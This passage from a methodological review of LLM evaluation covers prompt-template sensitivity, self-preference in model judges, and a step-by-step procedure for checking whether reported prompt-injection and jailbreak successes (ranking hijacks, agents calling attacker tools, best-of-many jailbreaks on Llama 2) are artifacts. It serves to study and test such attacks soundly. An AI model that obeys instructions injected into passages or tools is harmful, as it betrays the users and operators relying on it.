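| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

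Only the first two columns of figures compare the same models. The seven models differ more widely in ability, which makes their order easier to reproduce. On GPQA Diamond, a very hard science test, the order of the four open models changed considerably even with the model judge.

The MATH results suggest that automatic rules can also score answers well. The rules for MATH recognise equivalent expressions, and the correlation was 0.96 whether the rules or a language model did the scoring. Rigid scoring therefore probably caused much of the instability on the other tests.

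This is a scoring artifact if the claim is about what a model knows, like the faulty success rules in agent benchmarks. But a company whose software accepts only a single letter still has a problem if the model replies with a sentence.

### Stable averages and changing answers

Three students also marked a sample of the answers, covering 50 questions from each test under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the 12 answers were either all right or all wrong. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that the template hardly matters. But on the other 27%, whether the model was right depended on the template, and on GPQA Diamond the figure was 48%. Random sampling can't explain these changes, because the researchers always took the model's most likely output. An average can hide them, since a model that loses five correct answers under a new template and gains five others gets the same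 score.

*The Wording Effect* (2026) tests eight models on reworded problems from three benchmarks. Its worst-case score counts a problem as solved only if the model is right under every phrasing, and its best-case score requires just one correct answer. The average gap between the two is 74.7 points. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, for example, Phi-4 has an ordinary score of 93.4%, a worst-case score of 38.2% and a best-case score of 99.2%.

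These gaps exaggerate the effect of wording because they grow with the number of phrasings. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering each phrasing correctly, independently of the others. With 20 phrasings, it would get all of them right only 36% of the time ($0.95^{20}$) and would almost always get at least one right. The gap would be 64 points even though all the phrasings were equally hard.

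Researchers could check for this by repeating one phrasing 20 times with the model's normal random sampling. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for model judges, warns about the same problem, since a judge can give contradictory answers to an identical prompt. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that prompt rankings change with the random seed, particularly in small samples.

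A drop in average accuracy is better evidence of real sensitivity. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that paraphrasing ARC questions lowered the accuracy of two 7-billion-parameter models by 6 to 10 points. By contrast, Hua and colleagues found that open models' scores on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of about 1 point or less across templates. One likely reason is that they reworded only the instructions around each question. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports drops of up to about 21% from changes meant to preserve a question's meaning.

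How much prompt changes affect model rankings depends on the benchmark. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), changes to sentence structure barely affected the order of models on MMLU (a correlation of 0.99) but affected it more on two other benchmarks (0.87 on each). *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) finds that the questions that best separate models are also the most sensitive to test settings. Shortened benchmarks that keep only those questions may therefore produce less stable rankings.

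Paraphrasing can itself create a dataset artifact if it makes a question ambiguous or changes the right answer. A model may also do worse on a paraphrase because it had memorised the original. Still, many studies find an effect, so some sensitivity to question wording is probably real, even if rigid scoring explains most of the sensitivity to templates.

### What a model judge can hide

If a judge accepted every answer, every template would score 100% and prompt sensitivity would disappear. Stable scores are therefore not evidence that the judge is accurate. JudgeSense's consistency measure gives a perfect score to a judge that makes the same mistakes under both wordings of its instructions.

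The students' majority verdict agreed with the model judge at 0.92 overall but at only 0.67 on NarrativeQA, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The students agreed with one another least on SimpleQA and NarrativeQA, so some of those answers may be hard to mark.

Gemini 2.0 Flash was both the judge and one of the tested models, so it might have favoured its own answers. It apparently didn't on ARC-Challenge, where it gave them an average score of 95.1%, while GPT-4o-mini gave them 95.9%. Checking whether an answer matches a reference leaves little room for self-preference.

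The judge's verdicts can also depend on how its own prompt is worded. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the judge's instructions in five ways and ranked four models each time. When the judge assessed correctness on SQuAD v2, a reading test, the rankings correlated at only 0.18. On MT-Bench, which tests conversation, the order never changed. Each ranking used only 100 examples, so a few changed verdicts could have reversed the order of closely matched models. Hua and colleagues varied the judge on one test but did not report varying its instructions, so their study can't rule out this problem.

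### Good reasons for a judge to choose its own answer

A model may prefer its own answers because it is biased or because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B. Qwen preferred its own answers in 52.3% of comparisons, Llama preferred Qwen's in 50.0%, and a panel of three other models preferred Qwen's in 54.5%. Measured against the panel, Qwen may have slightly underrated its own answers, although a comparison with Llama alone would suggest self-preference.

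In a check of 100 comparisons between two Llama models, the panel agreed with human annotators on 74, and the overall win rate from its judgments differed from theirs by 3 points. Differences of 2 or 3 points from the panel are therefore weak evidence of bias in either direction.

Tasks with checkable answers don't need a panel. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used mathematics, factual questions and programming, and looked at cases where exactly one of two answers was right. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

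The 86% is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because it covers only problems that Qwen had failed to solve. A judge that can't solve a problem may not recognise a correct solution, whoever wrote it. To show self-preference, researchers need to compare the 86% with how often Qwen would choose another model's wrong answer to the same problems.

### Matching on quality

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, made that comparison. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference model's answer. They measured how likely the judge was to vote for its own answer, then replaced that answer with one from a third model that had also lost to the reference. If $s$ is the probability that the judge votes for the first of two answers, self-preference is the average of

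$$s(\text{own answer}, \text{reference}) - s(\text{third model's answer}, \text{reference})$$

over these questions. A judge that is merely confused should treat the two bad answers alike, so the difference should be close to zero.

In a hypothetical test, a judge compares its own answers with a rival's on 200 questions, and exactly one of the two answers to each question is right. The researcher then replaces the judge's answers with answers of equal quality from a third model.

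| Questions | Number | Votes for the judge's own answer | Votes for the third model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge right, rival wrong | 120 | 108 | 108 |
| Judge wrong, rival right | 80 | 40 | 36 |
| All | 200 | 148 | 144 |

The judge chooses its own answers 74% of the time, 14 points more than the 60% their quality warrants. But it also chooses the third model's equivalent answers 72% of the time, so only 2 points depend on who wrote the answer. On the 80 questions the judge got wrong, it chose its own answer 50% of the time and the third model's 45%, so self-preference accounts for 5 of the 50 points.

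### How many earlier findings survived

Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to the methods of four earlier studies, using 16 models and nine datasets. Of the 54 combinations of judge and dataset in their main results, 28 still showed statistically significant self-preference. In 21, the estimate fell to zero or below.

| Task | Results still significant | Largest remaining self-preference, in points |
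|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2 of 11 | 20.0 |
| Factual knowledge (MMLU) | 7 of 11 | 23.3 |
| Programming | 7 of 11 | 10.3 |
| Following instructions | 5 of 8 | 22.9 |
| Translation and truthfulness | 6 of 6 | 12.3 |
| Reading comprehension | 1 of 3 | 6.5 |
| News summaries | 0 of 4 | None |

The researchers report that ordinary judging errors account for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average. This figure matches the average reduction across their results when the news summaries are excluded, and it counts estimates below zero as reductions of more than 100%. Capping those reductions at 100% lowers the average to 85%, which still means that most votes for a judge's own bad answers were not evidence of favouritism.

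Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest judge, is a good example. Chen, Wang and colleagues had found that it favoured itself by 41.7 points compared with their panel, the largest gap among the Qwen sizes they tested. In the new analysis, it chose its own losing answers 49.8% of the time and other models' losing answers slightly more often. It was probably close to guessing, and a judge that guesses chooses its own answers half the time, however bad they are.

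Larger models kept more of their self-preference. Qwen2.5-72B still favoured its own wrong answers by 20 points in mathematics and 19 on MMLU. The mathematics result is based on only 20 questions, but the MMLU result is stronger evidence, with 50 questions and a very low p-value.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also finds that quality explains much of the raw self-preference effect. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap between its ratings of its own choices and its ratings of other models' choices, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's choices highly. After the researchers adjusted for quality and left out two judges that barely distinguished good work from bad, no positive self-preference remained, though individual judges still varied considerably.

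### When matched answers are not equal

Roytburg and colleagues' control could hide real self-preference if the third model's answers were better than the judge's, since two answers can lose to the reference by different margins. This may have happened with the news summaries, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose other models' losing summaries 18 to 23 points more often than their own. They may have been biased against their own summaries, or the other summaries may have been better. The summaries that replaced GPT-4's came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3, and a language model, GPT-5, had decided which summaries lost.

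Wrong answers to checkable questions are easier to match, though some are more plausible than others. Using only replacements with the same wrong answer left the overall pattern similar but changed individual results. Llama-3.3-70B's average self-preference across mathematics, programming and MMLU rose from 4.4 to 13.5 points, while Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 12.8 to 7.9. The control is therefore more reliable for the overall conclusion than for ranking judges by bias.

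Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to match answers more closely. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers to 100 prompts from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. They measured how often each of 20 judges chose its own answer in these pairs, whichever answer came first, and subtracted a baseline calculated from pairs written by other models.

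Seven of the judges failed a basic test of choosing the clearly better answer. Of the other 13, six favoured themselves, four favoured other models and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of equal pairs, compared with a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, compared with a baseline of 42%.

But the two scoring models' ratings of the same answer differed by an average of 0.54 points, more than twice the maximum difference allowed for calling two answers equal. If the scoring models overrated Claude's answers, Claude would have been right to prefer the alternatives. In a sample that deliberately included difficult cases, human reviewers agreed with about 80% of the researchers' decisions about which pairs were equal.

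The baseline also removes less than Yang and colleagues suggest when they say it cancels out a judge's preference for a certain style or length. The choice of target answer in each baseline pair is arbitrary, so the baseline mainly reflects how often the judge picks the same answer when the order is reversed. A judge that prefers long answers and writes long answers would still appear to favour itself.

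### The same answer before different judges

Another approach is to keep the answer fixed and change the judge. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven did. All eight models showed the effect, from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

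A judge's win rate for its own answers would have been a misleading measure of its bias. Qwen 3.5 122B preferred its own answer in only 30.2% of comparisons, but that was more than the other judges' rankings would imply. Claude Opus 5 preferred its own in 99.4%, but the other judges also ranked its answers highly, in about second place on average. Opus could therefore have raised its answers by only about one place. Its bias of 0.97 places is close to that maximum, so we can't conclude that it is less biased than GPT-5.6 Sol.

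Keeping the answer fixed controls for quality but not for the judges' preferences. A judge that favors detailed answers, whoever wrote them, will probably also write detailed answers. Showing the judges each author's name reduced self-preference slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same questions, so the effect doesn't depend on seeing the name. Ansari and colleagues suggest that style may be responsible.

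An experiment by Chen, Wang and colleagues supports this. After DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in the same lively style, Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. The rewriting might also have made the answers more equal in quality, although the researchers found little change in their content. Excluding a judge's own answers may not solve the problem, because judges also favour models that behave like them, according to evidence cited in *Who Judges Matters* (2026).

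The eight judges ranked their own answers about one place too high on average. They gave them an average place of about 3.4, but the places in any correct ranking of eight answers average 4.5. Doctors have not finished reviewing the medical answers and may find that some judges ranked their own answers correctly, but the average will still be too high whatever they decide.

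## What the cases share and a procedure for testing the artifact explanation

Researchers measured how much self-preference was real by replacing a judge's own answer with an equally bad one from another model. That control would not have helped with Touché 2020, where relevance labels were missing, or with an agent benchmark that added the attacker's tool to every plan. The table compares the seven cases and gives the most decisive control for each, counting the two studies of ranking attacks as one case.

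| Apparent weakness | Rival explanation | Control that did most to decide | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference models ignore the premise | The hypothesis gives away the label | Hide the premise, then rewrite it so that the answer changes | Mixed: the data had the flaw, but models mostly used the premise |
| Neural retrievers lose to BM25 on Touché 2020 | Very short documents and missing labels | Remove the short documents and judge the unjudged ones | Mixed: the flaws explain between a fifth and a half of the gap |
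| LLM rankers obey instructions hidden in passages | A flaw in the TREC passages | Run the same attacks on four other collections | Real, though its exact size is uncertain |
| Agents call an attacker's tools | The benchmark supplied the tool or counted legitimate calls | Stop adding the tool, and rescore saved runs | Mostly artifact, but Llama 3.3 remained vulnerable |
| Shopping assistants recommend altered listings | The test guaranteed that the search would find them | Repeat the search with the altered text | Mixed: mostly artifact for fixed instructions, real for the best adapted attacks |
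| Rewording a prompt template changes a model's score | Rigid rules reject correct answers | Rescore the same answers with a model judge | Mostly artifact for templates, probably real for question wording |
| Judges favour their own answers | Judges often fail to recognise the better answer, whoever wrote it | Swap in another model's equally bad answer | Mostly artifact, with some real bias left |

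None of the seven weaknesses disappeared completely. Measuring how much of a result remains after each correction is therefore more useful than asking whether the result is an artifact.

### Why each case needed a different control

In each case, the control that settled the question changed the suspected cause and kept most of the test the same. Running Agent Security Bench on new tasks would not have helped, because its software would have added the attacker's tool to the plans for those tasks too. Rescoring the ranker results would not have tested the effect of short passages, because even a perfect scorer would have counted the same switches.

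Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures a test's value by how differently two hypotheses predict its result. Kaur applies this to red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and the two hypotheses are that the model's risk is acceptable or elevated. The same calculation works for artifacts. If a result has probability $q_1$ under one hypothesis and $q_0$ under the other, observing it multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis against the second by $q_1/q_0$. The base-2 logarithm of that ratio gives the evidence in bits, and each bit doubles the odds.

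Suppose a researcher suspects that an attack works only because the passages are short, rather than because the model has a general weakness. A second attack on the same passages might be 90% likely to succeed under either explanation, so its success would provide $\log_2(0.9/0.9) = 0$ bits of evidence. The original attack on long documents might be 90% likely to succeed if the weakness is general and 10% likely if it depends on short passages. Success would then provide $\log_2(0.9/0.1) = 3.17$ bits of evidence and make the general weakness nine times more likely relative to the length explanation. These probabilities are invented, but researchers can write down rough values before a test and skip it if the two are equal.

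### The steps in order

The early steps need no new data, and the later steps depend on them. For example, comparing six datasets is pointless if the attack text never reached the model.

| Step | What it can exclude | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim and the population it covers | A conclusion about something the test did not measure | Every other explanation |
| 2. Rerun without an attack | Chance changes in the model's answers | Effects of added text, and flaws in the data or scoring |
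| 3. Insert a placebo | An effect of adding any text of that length in that place | Data that make real instructions unusually effective, and scoring errors |
| 4. Audit delivery, invalid outputs and scoring | Attacks that never arrived, selective exclusions and miscounted successes | Flaws in the documents, and unrealistic test conditions |
| 5. Vary the attack on the same data | A result peculiar to one attack text | Flaws in the data that help or hinder every attack |
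| 6. Vary the data with the same attack | A flaw peculiar to one dataset | Flaws that the datasets share, and flaws in the procedure |
| 7. Use newly written data | Memorised test items and flaws inherited from old collections | New flaws, and flaws in the procedure |
| 8. Test the whole system | A result that depends on skipping other stages | Differences between the tested system and other systems |

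### Stating the claim

A claim should name the models, the kind of documents, the attacker's knowledge and number of attempts, and what counts as success. "Qwen3-8B usually obeys an instruction at the end of a 50-word web passage when choosing between two passages" needs much less evidence than "AI search is easy to manipulate".

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions that together make comparing attack success rates meaningful. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the underlying quantities are worth comparing. The second is measurement validity, which means that the measured rates accurately estimate those quantities.

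Their main example of incoherence is a comparison of two ways to make Llama 2 13B comply with harmful requests. The published success rates were 89% and 31%. But for the first method, the researchers had generated 392 answers to each request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. For the second, they had generated a single answer. If every answer had only a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 would be harmful with a probability of

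$$1 - 0.99^{392} = 0.98.$$

The extra attempts alone could therefore account for a large gap. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers more random. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 purpose-built attacks reached 88% on the same model, although the two studies used different judges.

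Several comparisons among the seven cases have the same problem. For example, a higher attack success rate in pairwise than in setwise ranking is weak evidence that pairwise ranking is less secure, because an attacked passage competes with one other passage instead of three.

The second condition can fail because of the test data. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of supposedly harmful requests. Its political activities category had a success rate above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but answering would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy for only one of the category's ten requests. Seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. This dataset artifact made the models look unsafe for answering requests that the policy did not clearly prohibit.

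### Chance flips and the passages a model first rejected

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt because of random sampling or small differences in computation. Researchers can measure this variation by sending every clean prompt twice. They should also mix clean and attacked prompts, so that a change in the service during the experiment affects both. *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (2026), a study of attacks on text classifiers, did this in several experiments by sending all calls to a model in one shuffled batch.

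Chance flips matter more when researchers attack only the passages a model first rejected, as Yin and colleagues describe. Because these passages have already lost the clean comparison, any random change in the model's choice favours the attacked passage, and the experiment counts it as a success.

Suppose a model chooses passage A with probability $q$ each time it sees a pair and otherwise chooses B, and suppose the injection has no effect. The model may choose A first and then B, or B first and then A. Either way, the passage it first rejected wins the second time, and the apparent success rate is

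$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q).$$

If $q$ is 0.9, a useless attack appears to succeed 18% of the time. If $q$ is 0.7, the figure is 42%. For a set of $k$ passages that the model chooses with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_k$, with one rejected passage attacked at random, the apparent success rate is

$$\frac{1-\sum_i p_i^2}{k-1}.$$

With four passages and probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, it is 16%.

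This is regression to the mean. Some passages lose the first comparison partly through bad luck and tend to do better the next time. If two clean runs disagreed on 8% of pairs, chance alone could produce the 8% that Yin and colleagues measured for Qwen3-8B under criteria hijacking in pairwise ranking. But chance can't produce a pairwise rate above 50%, the largest possible value of $2q(1-q)$.

One solution is to run the clean comparison twice, using the first run to choose the targets and the second to measure how often those targets win without an attack. Another is to choose the targets by a fixed rule before running the model, then compare how often they win with and without the injection. Qian and colleagues describe such a rule in their appendix, where the target is the passage with the lower relevance grade, but their released code apparently works differently.

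A fixed rule also makes models easier to compare. A good ranker mostly rejects poor passages, while a weak ranker also rejects some good ones, so an attacker has an easier job with the weak ranker's rejects. *Can It Reach the Generator?* acknowledges this problem in its product tests, where it picked targets by their position in the model's own clean ranking. A different model would have faced attacks on different products.

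Selecting by score has a similar effect. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), which tests models as reviewers of scientific papers, reports that some models, including Llama-3.3-70B, initially gave very few papers a low score. With so few papers, a handful of changed scores can produce an extreme success rate. Any papers that scored low by chance would also tend to score higher on a second reading, even without an injection.

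### Placebo injections

A rerun measures how much rankings vary by chance, but not how much they change because a passage has become longer or stranger. A placebo injection measures the second effect by adding text of the same length in the same place, without an instruction to favour the passage. Without this control, we don't know for most models what share of successful ranking attacks a harmless insertion would explain.

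Related experiments have used placebos. *Extended to Reality* (2026), which studies injections on objects in three-dimensional scenes, used GPT-4o-mini to rate how plausible 150 images looked. It compared objects carrying the injected text, neutral text of the same length and no text. Objects with the injected text scored higher than those with none, but within about 3 points of those with neutral text. Without the neutral text for comparison, the whole increase might have looked like an effect of the instruction. The ratings measure plausibility, not attack success, so they don't indicate how large a placebo effect to expect in ranking.

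The best placebo depends on the rival explanation being tested. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) studies how a model repeatedly fed its own output responds to outside text inserted partway through. Each run with inserted text has a matching run with the same random seed and settings but no insertion. The inserted text may be an off-topic paragraph in the style of Wikipedia, 70 random words, or output from a different run. Comparing the paragraph with the random words would help separate the effect of coherent prose from that of length.

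Unlike those two placebos, the one in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the model directly, as an injection does. The paper compares a reminder to guard against seeing patterns that aren't there with a placebo reminder of about the same length that only asks for a careful, well-formatted answer. Both changed the model's internal activity related to instructions and structure, but only the real reminder substantially increased activity related to analytical and causal reasoning.

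Researchers could combine these ideas in a test of LLM rankers by adding four kinds of text to the same passages:

1. Neutral sentences of the same length as the attack
2. A harmless instruction, such as a request to read carefully
3. The attack's tag and layout, with an instruction that favours no passage
4. The full attack

If the third text works almost as well as the fourth, the model is responding more to the unusual format than to the instruction to favour a passage. Several versions of each text are better than one, because a single placebo might happen to be persuasive or off-putting.

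A placebo can also prevent a false alarm about a particular model. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers gave models fabricated research papers and measured whether the models' predictions changed. Claude's predictions moved in the direction of the papers, but they did not differ significantly from its predictions after reading unrelated text in a similar style.

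### Delivery, invalid outputs and scoring

Shaw's software checks that an attack reaches the model, but researchers also need to know that the attack can work. Kaur recommends a positive control, a model already known to have the weakness. For the ranking attacks, Llama-3.3-70B would be a good choice, because criteria hijacking succeeded against it in nearly every trial. If the attack fails on this model, the likely cause is a fault in the test, and low success rates on other models are then weak evidence that they resist the attack.

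Researchers should report the lowest and highest success rates possible, depending on how invalid outputs are counted, and compare how many outputs are invalid with and without the attack. If an injection makes answers unreadable, excluding those answers removes trials that the attack affected.

Measuring ordinary performance is just as important. InjecAgent, one of the agent benchmarks that Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested, uses tool calls fixed in advance and can't measure whether the agent completes the user's task. A defence that blocked everything would therefore get a perfect score. On AgentDojo, which does measure task completion, an injection detector lowered GPT-4o's completion rate from 83% to 41% even when there was no attack.

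Judges can also make equally safe models look different. Chouldechova and colleagues show that if the true attack success rate is $\alpha$, the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it miscounts as successes. In their example, two systems have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. That would happen if the judge's TPR and FPR were 76% and 16% for the first system, and 90% and 30% for the second. The judge makes the same number of mistakes on each system, but mistakes of different kinds.

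Researchers therefore need to check a judge separately for each model and each attack. If they can estimate the judge's TPR and FPR, they can recover the true rate by subtracting FPR from the measured rate and dividing by TPR − FPR. In the example, this gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60, which both equal 0.5.

### Crossing models, datasets and attacks

Once the scoring is reliable, researchers can vary the attack, because wording alone can greatly change the result. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*'s tests of Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest wording could nearly determine the outcome, while weaker ones had much less obvious effects. *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* sent 200 articles to the models clean and with 15 different insertions (five families of text in three positions each). In another part, it used 20 articles to search for an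 effective text and tested that text on 110 others. It also tested a plain note in the same position as the text found by the search, so that position could not explain a difference between the two.

To vary the attack and the data together, researchers can use a crossed design, which tests every model on every dataset with every attack. We can extend the equation for models and datasets from the ranker replication:

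$$y_{mda} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_d + \delta_a + (\alpha\beta)_{md} + (\alpha\delta)_{ma} + (\beta\delta)_{da} + (\alpha\beta\delta)_{mda}$$

As before, $\alpha_m$ and $\beta_d$ are the effects of the model and the dataset. The new term $\delta_a$ is the effect of the attack, and the terms in brackets are interactions. For example, $(\alpha\beta)_{md}$ would be large if one model had memorised one dataset, and $(\beta\delta)_{da}$ would be large if short passages helped one attack more than another.

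In the published ranker results, the difference in success between attacks depends very strongly on the model. In Yin and colleagues' pairwise results for 2019, objective hijacking was 96 points more successful than criteria hijacking against Qwen3-1.7B, but only 28 points more against Gemma-3-27B. For 2020, the differences were 95 and 34 points.

The design is most useful for detecting artifacts if researchers treat the clean rerun and the placebo as two more "attacks". Suppose an experiment produces these success rates, in percent:

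| Change to the passage | Short passages | Long documents |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean rerun) | 5 | 5 |
| Placebo | 20 | 8 |
| Attack | 80 | 68 |

The attack's rate is 12 points higher on short passages, and so is the placebo's. The attack adds 60 points to the placebo's rate on both kinds of text, so the difference between datasets comes from how easily any insertion disturbs the model's choice. If the placebo's rate had been 8% on both, the same 12-point difference in the attack's rate would suggest that instructions themselves work better in short passages.

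Rates close to 100% complicate the analysis because they have little room to rise. Statisticians often fit such models to the logarithm of the odds, where a rise from 98% to 99% is larger than one from 50% to 60%. An interaction may appear on only one of the two scales, percentage or log odds, so researchers should report which they used.

A crossed design still can't reveal a flaw that affects every dataset and every attack equally. Six collections are also a small sample for conclusions about datasets in general.

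### Crossing weaknesses with methods of measurement

Psychologists faced a similar problem with personality tests, where two questionnaires may agree only because both are questionnaires. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring several traits with several methods and comparing all the correlations. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate strongly, which they called convergent validity. They should also correlate more strongly than measures of different traits by the same method, which is one requirement for discriminant validity. If they correlate less strongly, the method may be producing much of the correlation between different traits.

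To try this with the ranking attacks, we can treat vulnerability to each attack as a trait and each way of ranking as a method. The table shows the correlations across the eight models in Yin and colleagues' rerun on the 2019 passages, calculated from their published success rates.

| | Pairwise, objective | Pairwise, criteria | Setwise, objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, criteria | −0.20 | | |
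| Setwise, objective | 0.09 | 0.78 | |
| Setwise, criteria | −0.19 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

Criteria hijacking narrowly passes. Its pairwise and setwise rates correlate at 0.90, slightly above the 0.87 between the two attacks in setwise ranking. Objective hijacking fails because its pairwise and setwise rates correlate at only 0.09. One likely reason is that its pairwise rates all lie between 90% and 100%, which leaves little variation between models to correlate. These figures are rough because they cover only eight models, but they give little support to the idea of a single "vulnerability to injection" that every attack and ranking method measures.

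Campbell and Fiske also distinguished validity from reliability, which is agreement between very similar methods. Yin and colleagues' correlations between datasets are closer to measures of reliability, because the attacks and how they were run stayed the same. A stronger test of validity would add a different outcome, such as whether a shopping assistant recommends a product, and an attack that contains no instructions.

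### New data and the whole system

Test collections become less trustworthy as researchers reuse them. The TREC Deep Learning track began with what its organisers called a blind single-shot evaluation. According to the *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track*, the test labels did not exist until every participant had submitted results. The organisers later warned in *TREC Deep Learning Track* (2021) that researchers can overuse a test set, and recommended making decisions on separate development data.

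An attack experiment can restore some of this protection with newly written documents and queries. Researchers should finalize the attack texts and scoring rules before seeing the new data. They should also write the new items by the same rules as the old ones, because a difference in style or difficulty could otherwise change the success rate.

New data should resemble the population the claim is about. Kaur compared two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages from chatbot users. The benchmark requests were more than three times as similar to one another as to the users' messages. But most users are not attackers, so the comparison doesn't show that the benchmarks are unlike real attacks.

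The last step is to test the whole system, ideally adding one stage at a time. In one experiment, *Can It Reach the Generator?* put a reranker in front of the generator and kept the same ten products, and the seven attacks' average success rate rose by 16.5 points. When the reranker passed on only five products, the rate fell by 4.6 points. A single before-and-after comparison would have hidden these opposite effects. Attacked products also had more influence on the generator when they appeared earlier in its input, which was not true of the reranker.

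### Counting queries instead of pairs

Every step requires deciding whether two success rates really differ, which depends on the number of independent trials. The 4,096 trials in each ranking experiment are not independent, because an attack that works well on one pair of passages will probably work well on other pairs for the same query.

The usual correction is the design effect. If $n$ trials fall into groups of average size $m$ and outcomes within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of trials is

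$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

The 2019 TREC passage task has 43 judged queries, so 4,096 pairs average 95.3 per query. If the correlation within a query is 0.1, the design effect is $1 + 94.3 \times 0.1 = 10.4$, and the 4,096 pairs carry about as much information as 393 independent ones. The value 0.1 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Correlation within a query | Effective pairs, 2019 (43 queries) | Effective pairs, 2020 (54 queries) |
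|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| 0.01 | 2,109 | 2,343 |
| 0.05 | 717 | 864 |
| 0.10 | 393 | 483 |
| 0.30 | 140 | 175 |

The counts of 43 and 54 queries are upper limits, because Yin and colleagues explain that the code uses only queries with enough relevance judgments. If 40 of the 2019 queries qualified, 393 would fall to 368. Their published totals and the default setting in ielab's code show that the limit is 4,096 pairs per experiment, although Yin and colleagues write at one point that it is 4,096 per query.

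Clustering makes the results less precise but doesn't bias them. Criteria hijacking succeeded in 71% of Yin and colleagues' pairwise trials against Gemma-3-27B. The 95% margin of error is about 1.4 points if all the trials are independent, and 4.5 points if they carry only as much information as 393 independent trials. Differences of 50 points between models are too large to be sampling error in either case, but differences of 3 or 4 points may not be.

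Sampling more pairs from the same queries adds little information. With 43 queries and a correlation of 0.1 between pairs from the same query, the effective number of pairs cannot exceed 430, however many the researcher adds. Twenty pairs per query, or 860 pairs, would give as much information as about 297 independent pairs. That is three-quarters of the information from about a fifth of the pairs, and the researcher could use the time saved to add more queries or datasets.

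Researchers can estimate the correlation from how much success rates vary between queries. With an average rate of 70% and 95 independent pairs per query, query success rates would have a standard deviation of about 5 points. With a correlation of 0.1, it would be about 15 points. A simple way to calculate a margin of error is to resample whole queries, keeping each query's pairs together. This doesn't fully account for passages that appear in several pairs, but it is much better than treating every pair as independent.

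### What a test with no successes can prove

The same counting problem affects claims of safety. Kaur calculates that a model which gives harmful answers 1% of the time has only a 0.5% chance of answering 520 independent prompts without one. A clean result is therefore strong evidence that the rate is below 1%. It is weak evidence that the rate is below 0.1%, because a model with a 0.1% rate would still have a 59% chance of a clean result. From 520 clean answers, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.57%.

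These figures require independent trials, and it can be hard to tell what counts as one trial. A tester who sends a hundred prompts, revising each in light of the last answer, has completed one trial in Kaur's terms. Sampling several responses to each prompt creates another difficulty. In Anthropic's report on Claude 2, testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, and the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal for 4 of the prompts. The report doesn't include the number of harmful responses among all 1,640, so we can calculate the rate per prompt but not per response.

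Near-copies, which are common in AdvBench, also make trials less independent. For grouped prompts, Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the harmful rate vary between groups. If AdvBench's requests came in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, a system with a 1% harmful rate would have about an 8% chance of a clean result under this model, compared with 0.5% if the requests were independent. To keep that chance below 5%, a tester would need more groups of requests, because adding near-copies to the existing groups would help much less.
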